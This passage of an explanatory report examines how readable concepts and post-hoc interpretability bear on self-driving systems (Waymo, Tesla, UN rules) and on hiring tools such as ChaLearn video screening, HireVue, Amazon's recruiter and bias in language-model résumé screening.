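Inserting the autoencoder made the driving slightly worse, because the autoencoder rebuilds x imperfectly. Silencing the features then raised the score to 13 percent above the original model's. The car drove more cautiously, making less progress but having fewer collisions and better lane discipline.

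This is good evidence that engineers can change a finished model's driving through its features, but weaker evidence that they understood the fault. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effect on the scores and did not establish what the features represented. Giving progress less weight when choosing a path might have had a similar effect. The choice of autoencoder also matters a good deal, since a larger one raised the overall score to 0.552 with no features silenced. Some of the gain over the original model could therefore come from variation caused by inserting any autoencoder.

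In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) obtained similar control over a model that uses one camera. Turning single features up or down changed the car's steering and braking in a predictable direction. Groups of features also revealed with 98.3 percent accuracy whether the route went left, right or straight on, but the model receives the route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. More usefully, the paper found that the camera image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features. The rest reflected the route and the car's recent motion.

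When the researchers used the features to correct the model's ranking of paths, its selection error fell by 3.4 percent. A similar correction without the features did less well, so the features contained useful information.

### The remaining case for building concepts in

Post-hoc methods have weakened the case for starting again with a readable design when the goal is to find faults. The post-hoc version of CW-Net pointed to the parked cars, and the sparse autoencoder revealed that the rear camera was unused. An engineer looking for problems can test a rough clue with an experiment, and loses little if the clue is wrong.

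For a safety case, an assessor who relies on a "close to pedestrian" score also has to know that it is accurate and that the car acts on it. CW-Net's concept scores are often inaccurate, and many sparse autoencoder features have no clear name. But building a model to be readable did not guarantee accuracy or use either, as Feifel's prototypes and the bird bottleneck show. CCW-Net gave the right concepts most of the influence, even though its developers added it to a finished network. When developers add the concepts seems to matter less than whether the decision has to be computed from them and whether training ties each one to its name.

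No study here trained the same planner both with and without reported concepts, so the size of any remaining advantage in driving is unknown. The closest comparison is the knee X-ray experiment, in which concepts learned during training matched the radiologists' scores better than concepts extracted afterwards. The difference could matter on the road if a planner never receives the information it needs to detect the cyclist. No method added later can recover that information, but a team that has to train the planner to report cyclists will find out early that it can't.

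## Waymo and Tesla: named objects or a single network

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, but they disagree about whether a driving system needs a readable stage between its sensors and its actions. Waymo's system produces a structured intermediate representation of objects, their attributes and the road layout, and uses it to check the car's planned path. Tesla uses an end-to-end model that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. The model can also produce readable descriptions, mainly to help engineers.

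### Waymo's objects and path check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a model with three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It locates objects and also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose individual meanings nobody has specified.
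- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations from camera images.
- A world decoder uses the output of the other two parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

Training adjusts all three parts together, so an error in the final path can change how the encoder represents a cyclist. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models with a similar structure to imitate it.

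A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explains why in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026): "You can't build trust with a black box." He argues that it is hard to understand how a single network makes decisions if it turns pixels directly into steering commands.

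Waymo's decoder receives the embeddings as well as the named objects, so the model, like the hybrid bird model, is not a bottleneck. A correct list of objects therefore does not show that the decoder based its path on them. The named objects are more useful in the validation layer, where they can help stop the car from following a bad path even if nobody knows why the decoder proposed it.

### A burning vehicle ahead

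Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it. Given the company's general description of the system, the car would probably respond as follows:

1. The encoder locates the vehicle, the other traffic and the edges of the road. It finds enough room to drive past.
2. The vision-language model detects the fire in the camera images and passes a warning to the decoder.
3. The decoder predicts how the other traffic will move and proposes turning round.
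4. The validation layer checks that the turn is within the car's physical limits, is legal and would not cross the path of an oncoming vehicle.
5. The car turns round.

If the second step failed, the decoder might propose driving past the fire. That path would pass a check of distances and traffic laws because the lane is clear. The validation layer could reject the path only if it received "on fire" as an attribute or had learned to recognise the danger in some other way. The knee model had the same problem with cysts.

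### Which checks need named objects

Some checks need only the proposed path. A car's tyres can hold it on a bend only up to a certain speed, whatever else is on the road. Other checks depend on knowing what is around the car. A simple rule might require enough room to stop behind a stationary lorry:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. For example, at 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 22 metres to stop. The rule would reject a path that brought the car within 20 metres of the lorry at that speed, but it would accept the same path if the encoder had missed the lorry.

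| Question | Information needed | Named objects needed from the driving system? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the car physically follow this path? | Path, speed and road grip | No |
| Will it hit something? | Positions and movements of objects | Yes, for a rule an engineer can read |
| Will it run a red light? | Signal colour and stop line | Yes, for a rule an engineer can read |
| Did the system detect the pedestrian? | Its list of objects and the true scene | Yes |
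| Did the car crash in a simulation? | The simulated scene and the car's movements | No |

A list of named objects lets engineers test detection separately from the rest of the system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the encoder found everything it should have. A crash in simulation shows only that something went wrong, but comparing the object list with the scene can show whether the fault began with detection.

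Waymo also uses the structured representation to build simulations and to help a separate model, the Critic, evaluate the driving. These uses could make the cars safer by helping engineers find and fix faults, even if the representation didn't improve the decoder's choice of path.

The validation layer has two weaknesses as a safeguard. The world decoder supplies signals for validating paths, so one mistake about the scene could affect both the path and the check, even though Waymo calls the layer independent. The layer is also partly learned. Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. An engineer can read a rule about stopping distance, but she has to test a learned judgement much as she would any other opaque model.

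In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai says that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo's experience is relevant because its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but the article gives no figures for the comparison. Axios also points out that Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators adopted its standards, because newer competitors would find them harder to meet.

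### Tesla's case for a single network

Tesla once used separate modules too, because they were easier to debug. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gives several reasons for switching to a single network. The first is that "codifying human values is really difficult". In one of his examples, a car can drive through a large puddle or go around it by entering the oncoming lane. An engineer would have to specify how bad each choice is and how that changes with visibility and traffic. A network can instead learn the trade-off from how people drive.

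Elluswamy also calls the boundary between perception and planning "very ill-defined". Tesla's cars have waited for chickens crossing a road and driven around geese standing still. A perception module that reported only "bird, five metres ahead" would omit the movements that distinguish the two cases. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) asks whether engineers should build a "chicken leg detector" to solve this problem.

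Third, he argues that training should reach every part of the system. In an October 2025 post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he writes that in Tesla's network "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The training algorithm uses gradients to determine how to change each adjustable number to reduce the final error. If engineers train a pedestrian detector separately, they may improve its test score without improving the driving.

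The second and third arguments are strong against older modular systems but weaker against Waymo's. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and its embeddings can carry details that the object list leaves out. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs, which is close to Elluswamy's view. Waymo's combination is not unusual. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems described as end-to-end keep structured representations. They think it matters more whether training and testing make those representations useful for safe planning.

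The argument about human values applies to Waymo's validation layer. A strict rule against entering the oncoming lane would block the sensible route around the puddle. A more flexible rule would have to weigh visibility, traffic and the size of the puddle, and Elluswamy says engineers cannot easily write down that judgement. Waymo could leave it to the learned part of the layer, but then the check would be harder to interpret.

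### Readable outputs for debugging

The network behind Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), does not have to list vehicles or road boundaries before it acts, but Elluswamy says engineers can prompt it to predict them, along with traffic lights, signs and the space that objects occupy. It can also answer questions in ordinary language about why it made a decision. It can reconstruct the car's surroundings in three dimensions too, which takes about 220 milliseconds according to the translation of Elluswamy's post in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025).

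Elluswamy says these outputs help engineers interpret the model and provide some safety guarantees. But he says only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary". Training on the auxiliary outputs can still improve the driving, much as concept labels improved the knee X-ray network that had no bottleneck. Engineers can attach these outputs during training, he says, and detach them when the car is driving.

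As with the post-hoc version of CW-Net, these outputs can show what information the network contains, but engineers would have to change its internal signals to find out whether it acts on that information. A spoken or written reason needs a similar test, because the network could produce a plausible reason that did not influence its action.

If the network instead produces its reasoning before choosing an action, that reasoning could affect the driving, but this alone would not show that the words accurately describe why the car acted as it did. Elluswamy says that Tesla's model can reason first when a situation requires it, and that a small version of the reasoning model already runs in version 14 of FSD. Reasoning in detail about every decision would take too long for a moving car.

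These tests are important because the network may learn shortcuts. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of driving gives it about two billion pieces of input, from which it must produce two outputs, steering and acceleration. He acknowledges that it can learn false correlations, which Tesla tries to prevent by selecting varied and unusual examples from its large fleet. In the puddle example, the blogger qwagrox suggests that a network that had learned to steer around dark, reflective areas might also steer around a sheet of black plastic. A readable output that labelled the plastic as a puddle would expose the mistake, but even if the label were correct, the steering might still respond to the dark surface.

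### Two safety records

In December 2025, after well over 100 million miles with nobody driving, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. In February 2026, Elluswamy said that Tesla cars using FSD travelled at least twice as many miles per collision as those driven manually, both on and off highways. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things.

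| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crashes with serious injuries | Collisions |
| Comparison | Human drivers | Tesla cars driven manually |
| Supervision | No driver | Mostly owners who supervise the system |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Mainly cameras |
| Maps | High-definition maps | Navigation maps |
| Operating area | Cities where Waymo offers rides | Roads where owners choose to use FSD |

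Supervision alone could make the crash records misleading. Suppose one system makes ten dangerous mistakes per million miles and its drivers prevent nine of the crashes, while another has no driver and makes one dangerous mistake, which causes a crash. Both would have one crash per million miles, although the first makes ten times as many mistakes. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin without a supervisor in the car, but Elluswamy's figure is for cars that customers own.

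Where and when each system drives also affects the comparison. Owners may turn FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, which would leave the harder miles in the manual group. Separating highways from other roads removes only part of this difference. Waymo chooses where it operates, so it can be compared fairly only with human drivers on similar streets.

Even a perfect comparison of the two companies would not show whether named objects make driving safer. Waymo says that lidar, radar and detailed maps are important to its safety, so any advantage could come from those rather than from readability. A better experiment would use the same car, sensors, maps and trained model, and compare its driving in simulation with and without the validation layer. It would also have to count the sensible paths that the layer blocked. Measuring the effect of readability itself would require a third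 version, with an opaque validation layer trained for the same job. As with the breast screening trial, a good safety record can justify using a system without showing which part of its design made it safe.

### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. The UN Regulation will bind the countries that apply it, such as European Union members and Japan, and they will recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, can each decide whether to adopt.

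The binding text has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the text will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It will apply only to systems that can perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, so it will not cover driver assistance that requires constant supervision, including the system behind Tesla's safety figure.

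Both texts require a safety case, in which the manufacturer must state its safety claims, explain the reasoning behind them and supply evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have an audited process for managing safety and report on how its cars perform after release. The rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a meeting recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

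The official descriptions of the draft UN regulation do not list interpretability among its requirements. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, lists the draft's contents as driving performance, safe interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. A proposed change recorded in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the human-driver standard as technology-neutral and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better. The draft did include a statement on the use of AI, which two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, sought to clarify in *ADS* (2025). The rules seem to allow either company's design if the evidence is good enough.

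A readable stage can make that evidence easier to collect. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will follow a dangerous path in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. It could test the whole system, or it could show that the planner proposes a dangerous path in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters and that the validation layer misses fewer than one in 100 of those paths. If the two kinds of failure are independent, then

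1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

A common statistical rule is that n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Testing the whole system would therefore take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 encounters for the planner and 300 dangerous paths for the validation layer, though combining the two results gives somewhat less confidence.

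The saving depends on the planner and the validation layer failing independently. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the planner may propose a dangerous path and the validation layer may lack the information to reject it. If every dangerous path arose this way and the layer had no other way to detect the pedestrian, the true limit would be one in 1,000, a hundred times worse than calculated. Engineers can test for this by deleting a pedestrian from the object list and checking whether the layer still blocks the path. This test is much easier when the system has an object list to edit.

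Readable stages could also help the officials who assess the case. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for an AI working group, says that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. An assessor without expertise in AI development can still ask how often the system misses a pedestrian at night and request the recordings behind the answer.

A manufacturer with a single network would have to rely more on tests of the whole system. Tesla has trained a second network to generate realistic video of what the cameras would see after each action, so that engineers can test new driving software on old incidents and invented dangers. Elluswamy shows one test in which a newer driving network gives more room to a pedestrian that an earlier version had passed too closely. The generated scene left out a stop sign that was in the original. He considers the sign unimportant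 in a test about a pedestrian, but an assessor would need evidence that its absence had not changed how the car drove.

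## Video interviews scored through personality traits

Software that screens job applicants may use concepts that describe a person's character, such as "agreeable" or "organised", whereas the concepts in a driving system name things on the road. In 2017 ChaLearn, a group that organises machine learning contests, ran a public challenge to build such software. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes the challenge and analyses its data.

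### The challenge and its five concepts

The organisers cut 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds each, from some 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera in English. The speakers were video bloggers, not job applicants. In the first stage, teams predicted whether each speaker would be invited to a job interview. In the second, they had to explain each prediction in words.

The training clips were also scored for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A system can estimate these traits from the video and then compute the invitation from them, as in a concept bottleneck model. The trait labels account for 91 percent of the variation in the invitation labels, so the model loses little by using only the traits.

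The winning system came from Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah, in *Multi-modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*. It works as follows:

1. A network trained to recognise seven emotions turns the face in each frame into a list of numbers, and the system summarises these over the clip. It adds a second description of the face's texture and movement.
2. Another program measures the voice, including its pitch and energy.
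3. A network trained to recognise objects describes the first frame, including the room behind the speaker.
4. One model uses the face and another uses the voice and scene. Each estimates the traits and the invitation score, and a random forest combines the estimates.
5. The system marks each trait as high or low, depending on whether it is above the training average. A decision tree turns the five marks into "invite" or "do not invite".
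6. A template turns the path through the tree into a sentence.

The tree first splits on agreeableness. If that is low, only three of the eight possible outcomes are invitations. Most of the tree's rules favour people with higher scores, but one rejects people for high openness when agreeableness is low and two other traits are high. Kaya and colleagues suggest that such people may seem insincere or arrogant. A reader can at least find this rule in the tree and question it.

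### How accurate the predictions were

The challenge scored each system by subtracting its average error from 1:

score = 1 − (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the invitation label for clip i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The winner scored 0.9209. Most labels are close to the average, so a program that gave every clip the average label would already score 0.8817. The table shows the errors themselves.

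| System | Information used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues | Face, voice and scene | 0.079 |
| Organisers' full model | Images, voice and transcript | 0.084 |
| Bottleneck using trait predictions | Face | 0.084 |
| Delft University of Technology | Facial movement and transcript | 0.112 |
| Organisers' text model | Transcript | 0.114 |
| Same prediction for everyone | None | 0.118 |

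The winner's error was about a third lower than the constant prediction's. When Escalante and colleagues changed the task to predicting whether an invitation score was above or below average, a version of the winning system was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

Even these figures may overstate how well a system would assess an employer's applicants, who would be new to it. About 84 percent of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied a training clip, so a system could do well partly by recognising a person or room from the training clips.

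Only the third system in the table computed the invitation from trait predictions alone. Its error was only slightly higher than the winner's, although it did not use the voice or the scene. A bottleneck therefore seems to reduce accuracy only a little here.

The winner is not a strict bottleneck, because its random forest also receives direct estimates of the invitation. The explanation comes from a separate decision tree, so it does not always describe the model that produced the winning score. If the forest and the tree disagree, the text begins with a warning about the disagreement and includes a suggestion that the person "may be re-evaluated".

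Kaya and colleagues report that the tree classified 94.2 percent of invitations correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 77.1 percent that a version of the full system achieved on test clips. The higher figure probably measures how well the tree fitted training clips, and should not be read as its accuracy on new people.

### What the jury rewarded

Seventy-two participants registered, but only two teams completed the explanation stage. Experts in psychology, recruitment and machine learning rated the teams' explanations from 0 to 5.

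| Criterion | Kaya and colleagues | Delft |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Relevance to the decision | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Help in understanding the model | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | 2.67 | 3.40 |

The organisers declared a tie. The Delft system is more readable in one sense, because its predictions come from weighted sums of named features, such as how often the speaker raised an eyebrow or how many different words they used. But the jury found its long reports full of percentiles less helpful than a sentence about personality.

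The jury could more easily judge how well an explanation read than whether it was true. To assess soundness, for instance, it had to consider whether the reasons "seem scientific". One of the winner's sample texts says that a woman was invited "due to her high apparent agreeableness and neuroticism impression". The organisers had reversed the neuroticism scale, so her high score meant that she seemed calm. A recruiter who believed the text would have thought that she seemed prone to anxiety and distress. The 2018 paper uses "non-neuroticism" instead, but the tree's calculation was the same under either name.

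The sentences about the source of an impression can also mislead, because they don't measure how much each source contributed. The system attributes a trait impression "primarily" to the face if the face model's score agrees with the final decision, even though the voice might have agreed with it too.

### Strangers' impressions

About 2,500 online workers supplied the labels. Each saw two clips side by side and chose which speaker seemed more friendly, authentic, organised, comfortable and imaginative, words that stood for the five traits. The worker then chose which speaker to invite to a job interview, without being told what the job was. A statistical model converted 321,684 comparisons into scores by finding the values that best fit the workers' choices.

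The traits are therefore impressions from a few seconds of video. No speaker took a personality test, and nobody measured their job performance. The close fit between traits and invitations is also less impressive because the same worker judged both, comparing the same two speakers at the same time. A worker who liked one speaker more could have chosen that speaker for every question. Kaya and colleagues describe the invitation label as a sign of a positive or negative general impression.

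People agreed about these impressions to some extent. Escalante and colleagues had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs and measured their disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It was lowest for "organised", at 0.72, and highest for "imaginative", at 0.85. With only two possible answers, those values would correspond to splits of roughly 80 to 20 and 72 to 28. Agreement was better than chance for all five traits, so the judges were responding to something in the videos.

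The speakers' words apparently had little influence on the invitation scores. Using the transcript alone reduced the error by only 4 percent compared with predicting the same score for everyone. By contrast, a system given one still image, including the face and the background, could tell above-average from below-average scores 71 percent of the time. Speakers in video blogs are not answering interview questions, so their words may have had little bearing on a job, but a still image has even less.

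### Differences by sex, ethnicity and age

Escalante and colleagues also labelled the speakers' sex and apparent ethnicity, and calculated how often each group received an above-average invitation score in 8,000 clips.

| Group | Share with an above-average invitation score |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% |
| Women | 56.0% |
| Asian | 56.2% |
| White | 53.9% |
| African American | 44.4% |

The correlations behind these gaps are weak. Sex, for example, accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in invitation scores. Yet a gap of 9.5 percentage points between white and African American speakers would matter a lot to applicants if an employer used the scores to decide whom to interview. The data cannot show how much of the gap comes from prejudice and how much from differences between the videos, and they contain no evidence that it reflects ability to do a job.

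Among people of working age, women's chances peaked between 19 and 24 and then fell, while men's rose with age. The winning system learned a similar pattern, with predictions that rose with age for men and peaked between 25 and 32 for women.

Someone checking the decision tree for discrimination would find no input for sex or ethnicity, but group differences enter earlier, through the concepts. African American speakers received lower scores on all five traits, so the tree could reject more of them, with "low agreeableness" as the stated reason. Removing information about sex from the system would not be easy either. Kaya and colleagues trained another model on the same kinds of face and voice features to choose between "lady" and "gentleman" in their sentences, and it identified the speaker's sex correctly in 99.3 percent of validation clips.

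### Accurate detection and validity for the job

A concept can be accurately detected and still be a bad reason for a decision. In the knee model, a bone spur is part of the definition of the disease, so a correct score is relevant by design. A score for "organised" has to pass three tests before an employer should use it:

- The score matches the impression that people form from the video.
- The impression matches how organised the person is.
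- Being organised helps people do this particular job well.

The challenge tested only the first. If a score's errors are unrelated to job performance, the other two limit what it can achieve:

r(score, performance) = r(score, impression) × r(impression, performance)

Suppose the score correlates with the impression at 0.8, the impression correlates with later performance at 0.1, and the score is related to performance only through the impression. The score then correlates with performance at 0.08. Even a video model that predicted the impression perfectly would raise this only to 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, since the challenge has no data on performance. Escalante and colleagues do cite research in organisational psychology that found tests of general mental ability predict job suitability better than personality does.

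Readability helps with this problem because applicants can see what to object to. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for "low apparent agreeableness" can ask what a stranger's impression of her face has to do with the work, which she could not do with an unexplained score of 0.43. But the same explanation may persuade a recruiter who would have distrusted the number, because its psychological terms make a dislike of someone's face sound like a finding about her character.

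Escalante and colleagues hoped that a model could use a person's face to explain why a biased human assessor had turned them down, or help applicants present themselves better. They did not want employers to use such systems to reject people. Strangers' impressions are the right thing to measure for the purposes they had in mind, but later work has sometimes failed to distinguish these impressions from a candidate's actual suitability. *Characterizing Hirability via Personality and Behavior* (2020) uses the challenge's data to study "hirability", which it defines as a candidate's suitability to be invited to an interview. The labels record only strangers' impressions, so they do not support a claim about suitability. Research on personality impressions from video has continued, for example in *Graph-Driven Multimodal Feature Learning Framework for Apparent Personality Assessment* (2025).

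### HireVue gives up facial analysis

Employers were already using commercial software that scored faces. HireVue, an American company, sold video interviews in which algorithms assessed candidates. The privacy organisation EPIC (2021) had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's measures of "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and other qualities were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

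HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, it had stopped in March 2020, after internal research found that language analysis had become more predictive and that visual analysis no longer added much. In the ChaLearn result, by contrast, the face helped most and the words hardly at all. Two likely reasons for the difference are that HireVue's candidates were answering interview questions and that a face is more useful for predicting first impressions than for predicting anything an employer needs to know.

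Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still used intonation and behaviour in its automated assessments. On the same day as its announcement, HireVue (2021) published an outside audit's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Fairness between groups is separate from validity, however, because a score unrelated to the job could still treat every group alike.

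Later lawsuits relied on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice. These lawsuits also did not address validity. In February 2024 a federal court allowed most of the claims in one case to proceed, as Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue expands biometric privacy law to AI video interview platform* explains. Three applicants dropped a federal case in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

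In June 2026 an Illinois state court preliminarily approved a $3.75 million settlement with HireVue. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) estimates that each eligible applicant who files a claim will get about $150. HireVue denies breaking the law and says it had retired the last of the disputed models by February 2023. The settlement does not establish whether a face or voice can reveal anything useful about an applicant.

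### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend it to job candidates as well as employees, because employers have more power than either.

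The ban covers only inferring emotion from biometric data, which include facial expressions, posture, voice and typing rhythm. Software may record that a candidate is smiling, but it may not conclude that she is happy. Inferring emotion from the text of an answer does not break this particular rule. The Commission wants "emotion" to be read broadly and warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

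It is less clear whether the ban covers personality traits. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* reports that the Act prohibits tools that infer personality traits and score people on them. The Commission's examples of emotions, such as anger, shame and amusement, do not include traits, which last longer than emotions. Forsal.pl's *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*, a Polish news article from July 2026, interprets the ban as covering judgements from a face or voice that a candidate is stressed, confident, sincere or enthusiastic.

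That reading would cause problems for the ChaLearn systems. To judge neuroticism, workers chose whether a speaker looked "comfortable" or "uneasy", which is close to judging an emotion, though "organised" is much further from describing an emotion. The winner's face network had also learned to recognise emotions, although the system used the network's internal numbers, not its emotion labels.

A regulator could more easily catch a system with named concepts here. If the system displays a score for "uneasy", the regulator has good evidence of what it infers. An opaque network that goes straight from video to invitation might respond to the same nervous expression without displaying a score for it, and the regulator would have to run experiments to find out. A company that wanted to avoid the ban could therefore have a reason to prefer the opaque design, unless regulators also demand evidence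 of what unnamed features respond to.

European authorities may soon look more closely at such systems, as Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement in 2027. Privacy law already restricts the recordings themselves. Legal 500's *Are Recordings Of Video Interviews With Job Applicants Permitted?* (2026) describes a case, not involving AI analysis, in which an Austrian agency was fined for recording job interviews without valid consent. The fine was later reduced to 22,000 euros.

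## Résumé screening and the attempt to remove race and sex

Software that processes only text can still favour applicants of one sex or race. Amazon found that an experimental recruiting tool it began building in 2014 discriminated against women. Reuters revealed the project in 2018, citing five people who knew about it. Daily Sabah's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiter after discovering it discriminated against women* (2018) reproduces the full Reuters report.

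### Amazon's recruiting tool

An Amazon team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, and the tool gave each applicant between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

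Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had identified, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms. If each term had its own weight, there were 25 million weights to check across the 500 models. Most of the bad ones would also be hard to spot. A weight on "women's" is as obvious a fault as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, but few people would object to a weight on "executed".

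The tool had other problems, including recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, according to The Daily Beast.

### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

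Many ordinary words can act as weak proxies for sex, and several together can form a strong one. Suppose a résumé contains five words that are each 1.5 times as common on women's résumés as on men's. If the words occur independently within each sex and half of all applicants are women, the odds that a woman wrote the résumé are 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1. That is a probability of 88 percent, compared with 60 percent based on one such word alone.

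In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much such clues matter. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence, which named the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. The models ranged in complexity from a weighted sum of the words present, which a person can read, to a neural network.

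For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of women and the share of men whom the model recognised correctly:

gap = share of women recognised − share of men recognised

When the biographies included names and pronouns, the simplest model recognised 71 percent of male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the surgeons it recognised was

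(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter using this model to find surgeons would therefore get a list that was 11.6 percent women. If each list supplied the candidates for the next, the share of women would keep falling.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But women still tended to do worse in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. For the simplest model, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

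The remaining words still contained much of the information about sex. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, one model identified the person's sex from these words 65.5 percent of the time, and a neural network did so 68.2 percent of the time. The network relied most on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". An editor could delete these too, but so many words correlate with sex that it would not be feasible to delete them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their sex.

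Newer language models pick up similar clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés by changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest a man or woman of one of four ethnicities. The 18 models tested could infer ethnicity and sex well, and favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men.

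### Hiring prompts with realistic details

An employer might leave the names in and tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. The shortest was a reminder of the law, and another was several paragraphs on fair hiring.

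These instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else. Averaged over the instructions, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points for all four openly available models. The researchers then added the name of a real company, job locations and text from the company's careers page. With details from Meta, the interview rate was higher for Black candidates than for white candidates by 11.6 points with Mistral Small and 10.3 points with Gemma-3 12B. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also had higher interview rates than men, though this difference was usually smaller.

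No instruction worked reliably. The second explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. With that instruction, Mistral Small's race gap was 4 points, but Gemma-3 12B's was still 10 and Gemini's was 11.

The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks left out language from Meta's careers page that welcomes people from varied backgrounds. That language might otherwise have explained the direction of the bias. An earlier study summarised by the University of Washington found the opposite bias, with three language models favouring names associated with white people 85 percent of the time. An employer therefore cannot assume which group a model will favour, and has to test again when it changes the model or the prompt.

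### Written reasons that left out race and sex

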